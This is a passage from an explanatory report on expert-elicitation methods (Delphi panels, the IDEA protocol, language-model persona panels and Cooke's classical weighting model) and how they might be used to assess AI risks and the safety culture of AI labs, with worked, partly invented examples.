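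Experiments on Delphi have had mixed results. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that, in most comparisons, Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups and simple averages of first answers. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to panels of specialists. In 2011 Fergus Bolger and colleagues tested whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or only induces agreement, and found that majority opinion strongly influenced how people revised their answers.

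*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), published by RAND itself, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated", and that better questionnaire methods should replace it for anything beyond informal exploration. Sackman also complained that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. A panel on lab culture could well have this problem, since many experts get their information about labs from the news. The organisers could test for it cheaply by giving the first questionnaire to a group of well-read outsiders. If the outsiders' scores match the panel's, the panel is probably adding little to what newspapers have already reported.

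### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger Delphi on AI, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 invitations whose outcome the organisers could trace, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The organisers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than others do.

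The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, the worst being a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups and industries were and how much responsibility each group had for dealing with the risk. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, unsigned comments and a summary of them.

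On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, their average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible, and considered users and the wider public most vulnerable.

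The highest figure was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, not about the true chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. We can't tell from the panel's agreement how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of experts.

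For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share of experts to choose the median itself. That minimum is given as more than 60% in the report's methods section but more than 50% in its supplement. The organisers explain that it would be too strict to expect 90% of experts to pick the same point, and too lax to declare consensus when they split evenly across three points. They set no threshold for severity, because a probability spread across five levels shows uncertainty that a verdict of "consensus" would hide.

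Experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, the highest rating, so the second condition is already met or nearly met. If the median is 3, far fewer than half may have chosen 3. A panel that rates labs from 1 to 5 should expect the same pattern, with more apparent agreement on the best and worst labs than on those in between.

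A total of 214 experts, or 79%, completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues do not report how far ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement existed at the start. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically. This saved the experts a lot of work but made it easiest to leave their answers unchanged, so if ratings moved little, the reason could be fatigue as well as conviction.

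The experts still disagreed on several points. When all of them chose up to three risks that worried them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 26.8%. They differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. They also disagreed about who is responsible. One expert argued that users should bear more of the blame than developers, just as people who commit knife crimes are more to blame than knife makers.

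Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement over vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it, but they consider the disagreement over responsibility largely a matter of values. Culture panels also face both kinds of question, such as whether staff at a lab can delay a release, which is factual, and how much delay a responsible lab should tolerate, which depends partly on values. More rounds may produce agreement on the second question, but there is no correct figure for the panel to get closer to. A variant called the Policy Delphi suits that question better because it aims to map opposing positions and the reasons for them.

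### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi in which experts first study the evidence and answer alone. They then discuss one another's estimates, usually with a facilitator, and answer again in private. Finally, the analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and the experts don't have to agree.

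Under the protocol, experts give four estimates for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, because they tend to give ranges that are too narrow when someone else sets the level. For the share of staff who could delay a release, an expert might give a range of 30% to 70%, a best guess of 45%, and a confidence of 60%. To compare her range with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, the analyst can rescale it to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives roughly 22% to 83%. This assumes that her doubt grows evenly in both directions, which may not be true.

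In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA in a two-hour online workshop on cybercrime. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then showed the experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if it had a language model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

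The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and gave both the same material. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three members of group A who answered began with estimates of 55%, 40% and 60% and ended with 60%, 55% and 60%. The two in group B began with 35% and 32% and both ended with 33%. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25.

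Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development was messier than isolated puzzles, so the model would help only a little. Five people are too few to show how often groups diverge in this way. But if there had been only one group, its organisers could have reported a near-consensus around 58% or around 33%, depending on who was in it.

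Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied IDEA on a larger scale. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist estimated ten parts of a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 sets of four answers. The specialists made their first estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop run by people with excellent forecasting records, and then revised them.

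The organisers had no true values to check the answers against, so they tested whether experts expressed more doubt when they were far from the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation was about as confident when her guesses were far from the average as when they were close to it. She may have been overconfident, but her confidence may also have been justified if she knew something the others didn't. The organisers also point out that the whole group could be far from the truth.

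The estimates also contained errors that an average would have hidden. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, even though the question was about how much AI would help attackers. Another gave the same answer at every capability level. An analyst who asks experts for their reasons can question such answers before including them in the result.

### Panels of language models

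Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say that a three-round Delphi with human experts takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, they replace the experts with five copies of a language model, each given a different professional persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each persona reads the evidence and writes an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the answers anonymously, and the personas then revise their estimates.

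Lorenz and Fritz could not check the estimates that matter most, since nobody knows the true values. Instead, they set tests that any reliable estimator should pass. In one, the panel had to predict how well an AI agent had done on a set of security tasks, given the results of other agents. Across three sets of tasks, the predictions of two leading models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the accuracy largely disappeared, which suggests the models had been using relevant knowledge.

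These predictions came from a single round, so they provide no evidence that feedback makes model panels more accurate. The panels' uncertainty ranges were also poorly calibrated, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set.

Comparisons with human experts were harder to interpret. On the malware questions from the IDEA workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two human groups differed by about 17 points, so whether the model agreed with the experts depended on which group it was compared with. On the ransomware questions, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but less close for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers.

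Feedback can lead a panelist to abandon a correct answer, as it did on one ransomware question. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The designers wanted estimates of the average payment, but four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. In the Claude panel, the persona that had read the question correctly started at $575,000, but after seeing the mediator's summary it called itself an outlier and dropped to $275,000. Its counterpart in the GPT panel kept its answer and said the others were probably confusing two quantities. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona in both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

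The personas were less diverse than they appeared. On the ransomware questions, different personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Agreement among five personas on the same model is therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the differences between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

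A model panel would have another weakness in judging lab culture. Models could predict the security results because they knew a lot about the agents involved, but little of what happens inside labs reaches the public text they learn from. Some would also be rating the company that made them. A model panel is most promising as a rehearsal for a human one. If five personas read a question about staff objections in two different ways, human experts may do so too, and running the personas before recruiting the experts costs very little.

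### A Delphi on lab culture

Safety researchers in other industries have used Delphi panels to decide what to look for. *Investigating the factors that define and influence safety culture* (Ortega, Paes and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews and questionnaires in a two-round study of construction in New Zealand. Thirty-two experienced safety professionals took part in the first round and 26 in the second. The participants ranked leadership commitment as the most important influence on safety culture, followed by experience and mindset, and then communication.

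A similar panel for AI labs could produce an agreed list of indicators. It might have 24 members, including former lab employees, auditors, inspectors from nuclear power and aviation, and lawyers who represent whistleblowers. The malware workshop is a reason to divide them into two groups of 12 that have no contact until the end, so that agreement between the groups can't come from one persuasive speaker.

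In the first round, each member would answer an open question: "What could an outsider find out about a lab that would change your mind about how it treats risk?" The organisers would merge duplicates and turn the suggestions into items that pass the clarity test. They would also add a useless decoy item, such as a count of the word "safety" on the lab's home page, because a panel that approves the decoy is probably approving everything.

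In the second round, members would rate from 1 to 5 how much each item would help to distinguish a sound culture from a poor one, and give reasons. They would also say whether an outsider could obtain the information and how easily a lab could fake it. In the third round, they would see their own group's ratings and reasons and rate the items again. The organisers would announce at the start that an indicator goes on the list if it meets two conditions. At least 9 of the 12 members in each group must rate it 4 or 5, and no more than two members in either group may have switched between 3 or lower and 4 or higher, in either direction, between the last two rounds. In the invented results below, all four items met the second condition.

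| Candidate indicator | Group A: ratings of 4 or 5 | Group B: ratings of 4 or 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to staff who objected to a release | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | Listed |
| Share of staff who say they could delay a release safely | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Listed |
| Number of incidents the lab has reported | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | Disputed |
| Mentions of "safety" on the home page | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Dropped |

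The disputed item deserves as much attention as the listed ones. Group A may see many incidents as a sign of carelessness, while group B, like INSAG, gives credit for honest reporting. The organisers should publish both arguments and perhaps look for a better item, such as the share of incidents that led the lab to change how it runs its tests.

### Agreement on a score

After finishing the list, the organisers might ask the same panel to score the labs. Suppose all 12 members of group A give lab X a 2 out of 5, and all base their scores on the same news story, which reported that the lab had dismissed an engineer who objected to a release. If the story carries the same weight as the Hugging Face break-in did in the earlier example, it takes an undecided reader to odds of 2 to 1 that the culture is poor, or 67%. Twelve experts with separate evidence of that strength would together justify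 odds of 4,096 to 1. Because these 12 share one story, their unanimous score justifies only 67%.

The same people also agreed that an outsider should find out what happened to staff who objected. That agreement has a broader basis because they reached it from different experiences. An inspector may have seen a reactor operator ignore its engineers, an accident investigator may have read a pilot's unanswered warnings, and a former lab employee may have watched colleagues stop speaking up. They also needed to know only what matters, while scoring lab X also requires them to know the facts about it and share a standard for judging it.

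An auditor now uses the panel's indicator and interviews staff at lab X. She learns that the lab dismissed the engineer for leaking customer data and delayed two other releases after staff objected. These findings remove the basis for all 12 scores. The indicator is still useful, since it led her to ask the right question.

Experts can agree on indicators and still be wrong. The 12 experts may have absorbed the same professional orthodoxy, and no measure of agreement can detect an error that everyone shares. But an auditor can test an indicator at labs the panel has never discussed, and she may find that it doesn't distinguish careful labs from careless ones. If the panel has agreed only on a score of 2, she has nothing to test until someone asks the experts for their reasons.

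## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

A Delphi panel can bring experts' answers closer together, but it gives the analyst no way to tell whose answers deserve the most trust. In the classical model, the analyst judges this by asking experts calibration questions along with the target questions. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst already does or soon will. The analyst scores each expert on the calibration questions and gives the better scorers more influence over the answers to the target questions.

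The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the model in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the problem it addresses to a 1975 reactor safety study. In that study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened its use of expert judgment to scientific review and found large differences of opinion, so it needed a reason for combining the opinions one way rather than another.

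### Experts as hypotheses

An expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a quantity divides its possible values into four bins. In her view, the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest percentile, a 45% chance of falling in each of the two middle bins, and a 5% chance of falling above the highest percentile. One true value can't show that she is wrong, but if she answers ten such questions, the analyst can test whether the true values fall in each bin about as often as she predicted. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, therefore treats each expert as "a statistical hypothesis".

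Colson and Cooke explain the logic by counting surprises, meaning true values outside an expert's 90% range. An expert whose ranges are sound should expect one surprise in ten questions. She has a 7% chance of three or more, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. An expert with five surprises has either had very bad luck or given ranges that are too narrow.

These probabilities are p-values, which scientists often use to reject a hypothesis. Cooke uses them to measure how well the data support an expert's claim, so an expert with a p-value of 0.04 has a low score but hasn't failed a test.

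The hypothesis also assumes that surprises on different questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that even an ideal expert's surprises can be correlated when the questions share a cause. For example, if five of ten calibration questions are about staff departures at AI labs, an unexpected hiring war could raise all five figures and give the expert five surprises from one event. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 calibration questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A panel on AI labs would be especially exposed to this problem because there are few labs and the same news affects most of them.

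### Four principles

Cooke aims for what he calls rational consensus, in which the experts agree in advance to a method for combining their answers. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), he says an expert may keep her own opinion, but if she rejects the panel's answer, she must show how the method broke its conditions or how to improve those conditions.

The first of the four conditions, accountability, means that outsiders can trace and reproduce every step from the experts' answers to the result. Empirical control means that data could show the answers to be wrong. Cooke considers this the most consequential condition and compares it to Karl Popper's idea that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Neutrality means that experts do best by saying what they believe. Fairness means that the analyst doesn't judge experts before seeing how they perform.

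The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies arguably meets the fairness condition, since every reviewer's grade counts equally. However, it lacks empirical control because no observation could show that a reviewer's grade of C was wrong. Its confidential grades also limit its accountability.

### Statistical accuracy

Let *N* be the number of calibration questions, *p* the expected shares of true values in the four bins (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and *s* the shares the analyst observes. The relative information between them is

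*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they move apart. The analyst multiplies it by 2*N*. If the expert's claim is true and *N* is large, this number follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth). The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that such a distribution produces a number at least as large as hers.

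Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions. For expert A, one true value falls in the lowest bin, four in each of the middle bins and one in the highest. Her relative information is

2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444.

Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large 83% of the time, so her accuracy is 0.83. For Expert B, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The same calculation gives 15.0 and an accuracy of 0.0018. For Expert C, the counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, which give 6.2 and an accuracy of 0.10.

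A's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because a bin can't contain half a true value. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

Using four bins catches errors that counting surprises would miss. An expert could have no surprises but set her median too high on nine questions out of ten. Her counts would be 0, 9, 1 and 0, and her accuracy 0.024. Excessive caution is harder to detect, since an expert whose ranges are so wide that her counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0 still scores 0.55.

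Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe an expert with A's counts and a second expert who gives the same answers except for four medians, which are exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, the second expert's counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her score is lower, at 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. They also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

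Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that most panels have such differences. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05.

### Information

An expert who answers every percentage question with 5, 50 and 95 may be accurate, but the answers aren't useful because they say only that a percentage lies between 0 and 100. The information score measures how much more concentrated an expert's answers are than these.

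To calculate the information score, the analyst first chooses a background measure, which represents knowing nothing except a plausible range. This is usually a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to every part of the range. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' percentiles and the true value, if known, and is then extended at each end by 10% of that distance. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100. If the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane recommend a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale.

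The analyst then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of her four bins. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the whole range that the bins cover, her information score for the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄).

An answer of 30, 50 and 70 divides the range into bins of 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and scores 0.55. An answer of 35, 50 and 65 scores 0.79, and 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. An answer of 5, 50 and 95 scores zero. An expert's overall information score is the average of her scores across the calibration questions.

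The score depends on how the probability is spread within the 90% range as well as on the range's width. An answer of 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, although its range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because it puts 45% of the probability in the two percentage points between 15 and 17.

The information score has no units, so an analyst can average it across questions measured in different units. A standard measure of spread would be easier to explain, but she couldn't sensibly average a spread of 20 percentage points with one of $3 million. However, the information score depends on the background range, and therefore on the other experts' answers. An answer of 5 to 6 gets a higher score if the panel's answers run from 1 to 100 than if they run from 1 to 10. For this reason, Cooke warns against comparing information scores between studies.

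### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is her accuracy multiplied by her information score. If her accuracy is below a cut-off, her weight is zero. The analyst divides each remaining expert's combined score by the sum of those scores, so the weights add up to 1. In the table, expert A's answers are all as concentrated as 30, 50 and 70, expert B's as 40, 50 and 60, and expert C's as 35, 50 and 65.

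| Expert | True values in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Combined score | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 85% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 15% |

Multiplying the scores prevents an expert from making up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. If the analyst added them instead, B would get a third of the weight, more than C, because of the overconfidence that caused her six surprises. With multiplication, B would need an information score of about 250 to match A. When Hanea and Nane simulated whole-number answers to percentage questions, no information score was higher than 3.5.

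Accuracy affects the product more than information does because accuracy scores vary much more. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude. Halving the width of a range, for example from 30, 50 and 70 to 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the information score. C had two more surprises than A and an accuracy score about an eighth of A's, while B had two more than C and a score less than a fiftieth of C's.

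When experts are all reasonably accurate, how informative they are still affects their weights. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine experts on invasive species in the Great Lakes, whose accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. Only two experts received any weight. One was almost five times as accurate as the other but much less informative, so the weights were 65% and 35%. The least accurate expert gave the most informative answers to the target questions but received no weight.

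The cut-off is there for neutrality. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert gets her best expected score only by stating her true beliefs. With enough calibration questions, an expert who misstates her beliefs falls below the cut-off and gets no weight, however narrow her ranges are. This guarantee holds in the limit of many questions, so it is weaker with ten.

The theory doesn't determine the cut-off, and Cooke describes three options. The analyst can include everyone, use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or search for the best value. To search, she tries each expert's accuracy as the cut-off, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and information.

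Such a search often leaves very few experts. In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, when each expert's weight was the same for every question, a single expert received all the weight. Cooke replies that a zero weight isn't a rejection, since it usually means other experts' answers already cover what that expert had to offer. That may be true, but a lab with a poor rating would object, with some justification, that the panel's verdict was one person's opinion. A fixed threshold of 0.05 seems better suited to a public rating, as long as the organisers announce it before they see any scores.

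### A pooled answer about lab X

Suppose the three experts then answer the earlier question about what share of lab X's technical staff would say they could safely get a release delayed. The analyst combines their distributions by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they give each possible value. For example, A gives a 4.3% chance that at least 70% of staff would agree, and C gives 32%. The combined probability is 0.85 × 4.3% + 0.15 × 32%, or about 8%.

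| Source of the answer | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance that at least 70% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 35 | 65 | 4% |
| Expert B | 75 | 80 | 90 | 95% |
| Expert C | 30 | 60 | 85 | 32% |
| Equal weights | 14 | 63 | 89 | 44% |
| Performance weights | 10 | 39 | 79 | 8% |

Equal weights give lab X a nearly even chance of reaching the 70% benchmark, but with performance weights it will probably fall well short. An insurer deciding whether to demand an audit could reach opposite conclusions from the same three answers, depending on the weights.

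The difference comes entirely from ten calibration questions on other topics. If B is a former employee of lab X who has talked to dozens of her old colleagues, the weights don't reflect the best evidence on the panel. Her calibration answers show that her ranges tend to be too narrow, but her median of 80 could still be close to the truth. The analyst should read her reasons before publishing the 8%.

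The exact weights also change easily. If four of A's calibration medians had been exactly right, as in Hanea and Nane's example, her accuracy would be 0.39 and her weight would fall from 85% to about 73%, assuming her information score stayed the same. The advice to ignore small differences between accuracy scores above 0.05 is sensible, but those differences still affect the weights.

### Global and item weights

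The weights described so far are global, meaning that an expert's weight is the same on every question. Item weights vary by question because they use the expert's information score on that question instead of her average information score. Her accuracy score stays the same, since the analyst can measure accuracy only over the whole set of calibration questions.

On the question about lab X, A's answer has an information score of 0.32 and C's has 0.30. C gave narrower answers than A to the calibration questions, but not to this one. Item weights therefore give A 90% and C 10%.

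Suppose A knows lab X only from its website and answers 5, 45 and 90. Her information score for the question is just 0.02. With global weights, she would still get 85% of the weight, so her poorly informed answer would dominate the result. Item weights would reduce her share to about 33% and give C the other 67%.

Item weights look more suitable for judging labs, because most experts know one or two labs much better than the rest. But item weights work only if experts give wider ranges when they know less. An expert who is equally confident about every lab doesn't get less weight on the labs she knows less well. Cooke says that, anecdotally, item weights do better as experts receive more training in giving probabilities.

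### Averaging percentiles

It would be simpler to average the experts' 5th percentiles, then their 50th, then their 95th, which requires no bins or background range. But when experts disagree, the result can be very different from an average of their distributions.

Suppose one expert gives 5, 15 and 25 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and another gives 75, 85 and 95. Averaging their percentiles gives 40, 50 and 60, which implies a 90% chance that the truth lies between 40 and 60, even though each expert gave that range only about a 1% chance. Averaging their distributions instead gives 6, 50 and 94, with nearly all the probability in two humps, one around each expert's answer.

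Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains how averaging experts' percentiles differs from averaging their distributions. When an analyst averages percentiles, the new range is as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, no matter how far apart those ranges are. When she averages distributions with equal weights, the variance of the result is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between experts makes the result more uncertain. Averaging percentiles also amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching percentiles. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. For 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

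Cooke tested both methods on the calibration questions from 49 studies. The averaged percentiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy in 28 studies, compared with two studies for distributions averaged with equal weights and three for performance-weighted distributions.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, are more favourable to averaging percentiles. They show that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging distributions, but always a narrower distribution. Averaged percentiles also performed better on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, even where averaged distributions were already overconfident.

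The two findings may each be right for a different kind of panel. Economic forecasters work from the same published statistics, so their ranges probably overlap and averaging percentiles hides little disagreement. Experts on lab culture may have seen very different evidence. A former employee who left in 2024 and an auditor who visited last month could give ranges that don't overlap. Such a panel should average distributions, so that anyone using its answer can see the disagreement.

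Cooke recommends averaging percentiles for a different task, estimating a quantity that lies between two others. If an expert has given percentiles for a lab's survey result in March 2027 and March 2029, an analyst can average them to estimate the result for March 2028. Averaging the two distributions instead could produce more uncertainty than either one has, which would make little sense for a date in between.

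### Letter grades and undefined scales

The classical model can't use a letter grade, because a grade has no true value for the analyst to place in a bin. Turning the grade into a number doesn't help. If a reviewer gives a lab 2 out of 4 for governance, with a 90% range of 1 to 3, there is still no true score to compare with that range.

In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke argues that a term gets its practical meaning from what it implies for statements that don't contain it. "40% of staff would agree with this sentence" has implications for what a surveyor would find, but a grade of C for safety culture on its own, which already fails the clarity test, implies very little. Cooke calls numbers that nobody tries to validate "Happy Numbers" because they make people happy.

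Behavioural anchors make the scores on a scale clearer, but the scale still doesn't suit percentiles, which require a quantity that can take any value in a range. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who thinks that one out of ten coral reefs will become diseased. If her median is 1, the only lower whole number for her 5th percentile is 0, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, an expert whose median is 1 has no lower score to choose. Small counts, such as the number of releases a lab delayed last year, cause the same problem.

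Cooke's 1991 book includes a version of the model for quantities that fall into separate categories, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more calibration questions. Hanea and Nane also advise against mixing the two types of question in one study.

Weights based on experts' answers to percentile questions may not be valid for their anchored ratings or letter grades. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In the studies they cite, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

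### What a panel on lab culture would have to change

To use the classical model, a culture panel would first have to replace its grades with percentile questions. Three for each of nine labs would make 27 target questions. For up to 35 targets, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions and at least a full-day workshop. With 15 calibration questions, each expert would give 126 numbers, three percentiles for each of 42 questions. Cooke says a one-on-one interview must not exceed four hours, so a panel using interviews might need several sessions or fewer labs.

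The calibration questions would be the hardest part, since they should have the same form as the target questions and come from the same field. Researchers who elicit judgments about AI risk haven't solved this problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses simple calibration exercises to train experts to reason about probabilities, not to weight their judgments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge".

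The organisers would also have to set the cut-off, the background ranges and the type of weights before seeing any answers, and get the experts to accept them. Afterwards, they should publish every expert's answers and scores, without names if necessary.

Neutrality would be harder to achieve than in most panels, because some experts will have been dismissed by a lab, own shares in one or work for a competitor. The scoring rule rewards honesty only on the calibration questions, because the target questions have no true value to score against. An expert with a grudge could answer the calibration questions honestly, earn a large weight and then use it against her former employer. Mixing the two types of question would make this more difficult, provided that the calibration questions are forecasts. A question about next month's figures looks much like a target question, while experts can easily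 spot one about last year's published figures.

Even with these changes, the model may not suit the subject. Colson and Cooke describe the ideal target as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. The result of an anonymous staff survey at a lab that refuses to hold one fits that description well. But Colson and Cooke also warn that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, as a lab's response to objections does. The calibration scores would give some indication of whether the panel has that expertise. In about a fifth of the 33 studies Colson and Cooke reviewed, no expert scored above 0.05. If that happened on a culture panel, the organisers should report that they had found nobody whose ranges they could trust, rather than give all the weight to the least inaccurate expert.

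## Does weighting experts by performance improve the result?

In the invented example about lab X, equal weights gave a 44% chance that at least 70% of staff would agree, while performance weights gave 8%. An analyst can calculate the equal-weight answer at once. To get the performance-weighted answer, she has to write calibration questions, persuade experts to answer them and find out the true values. Cooke and Goossens (2008) say in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that most full studies took one to three months of one person's work, and that leaving out the calibration questions would save some of that work. Researchers have since argued about whether the extra work improves the answers.

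### Tests on the same questions

Cooke and Goossens collected results from 45 expert panels that had used the classical model, on subjects from crane failures to volcanoes. They pooled each panel's answers using performance weights and then equal weights, and scored both pools on the calibration questions. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 44 of the 45 panels. In 15 of them, it gave all the weight to one expert.

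This comparison is biased in favor of performance weighting because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. Luck also has a large effect on the scores when there are so few questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 14% chance of scoring higher on ten calibration questions, and a 24% chance on five. An expert who gets a large weight through luck will probably do worse on the next set of questions.

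### Holding questions back

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well about 21% of the time, so the test gave little reason to prefer either.

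In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) confirmed the half of these results that he checked, but he objected to the procedure. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. He later illustrated this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so they earn equal weights and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 32%. The test then scores the pool on that toss. Over ten tosses, these penalties multiply to a factor of about 87, even though the original pool would do no worse than equal weights on new tosses.

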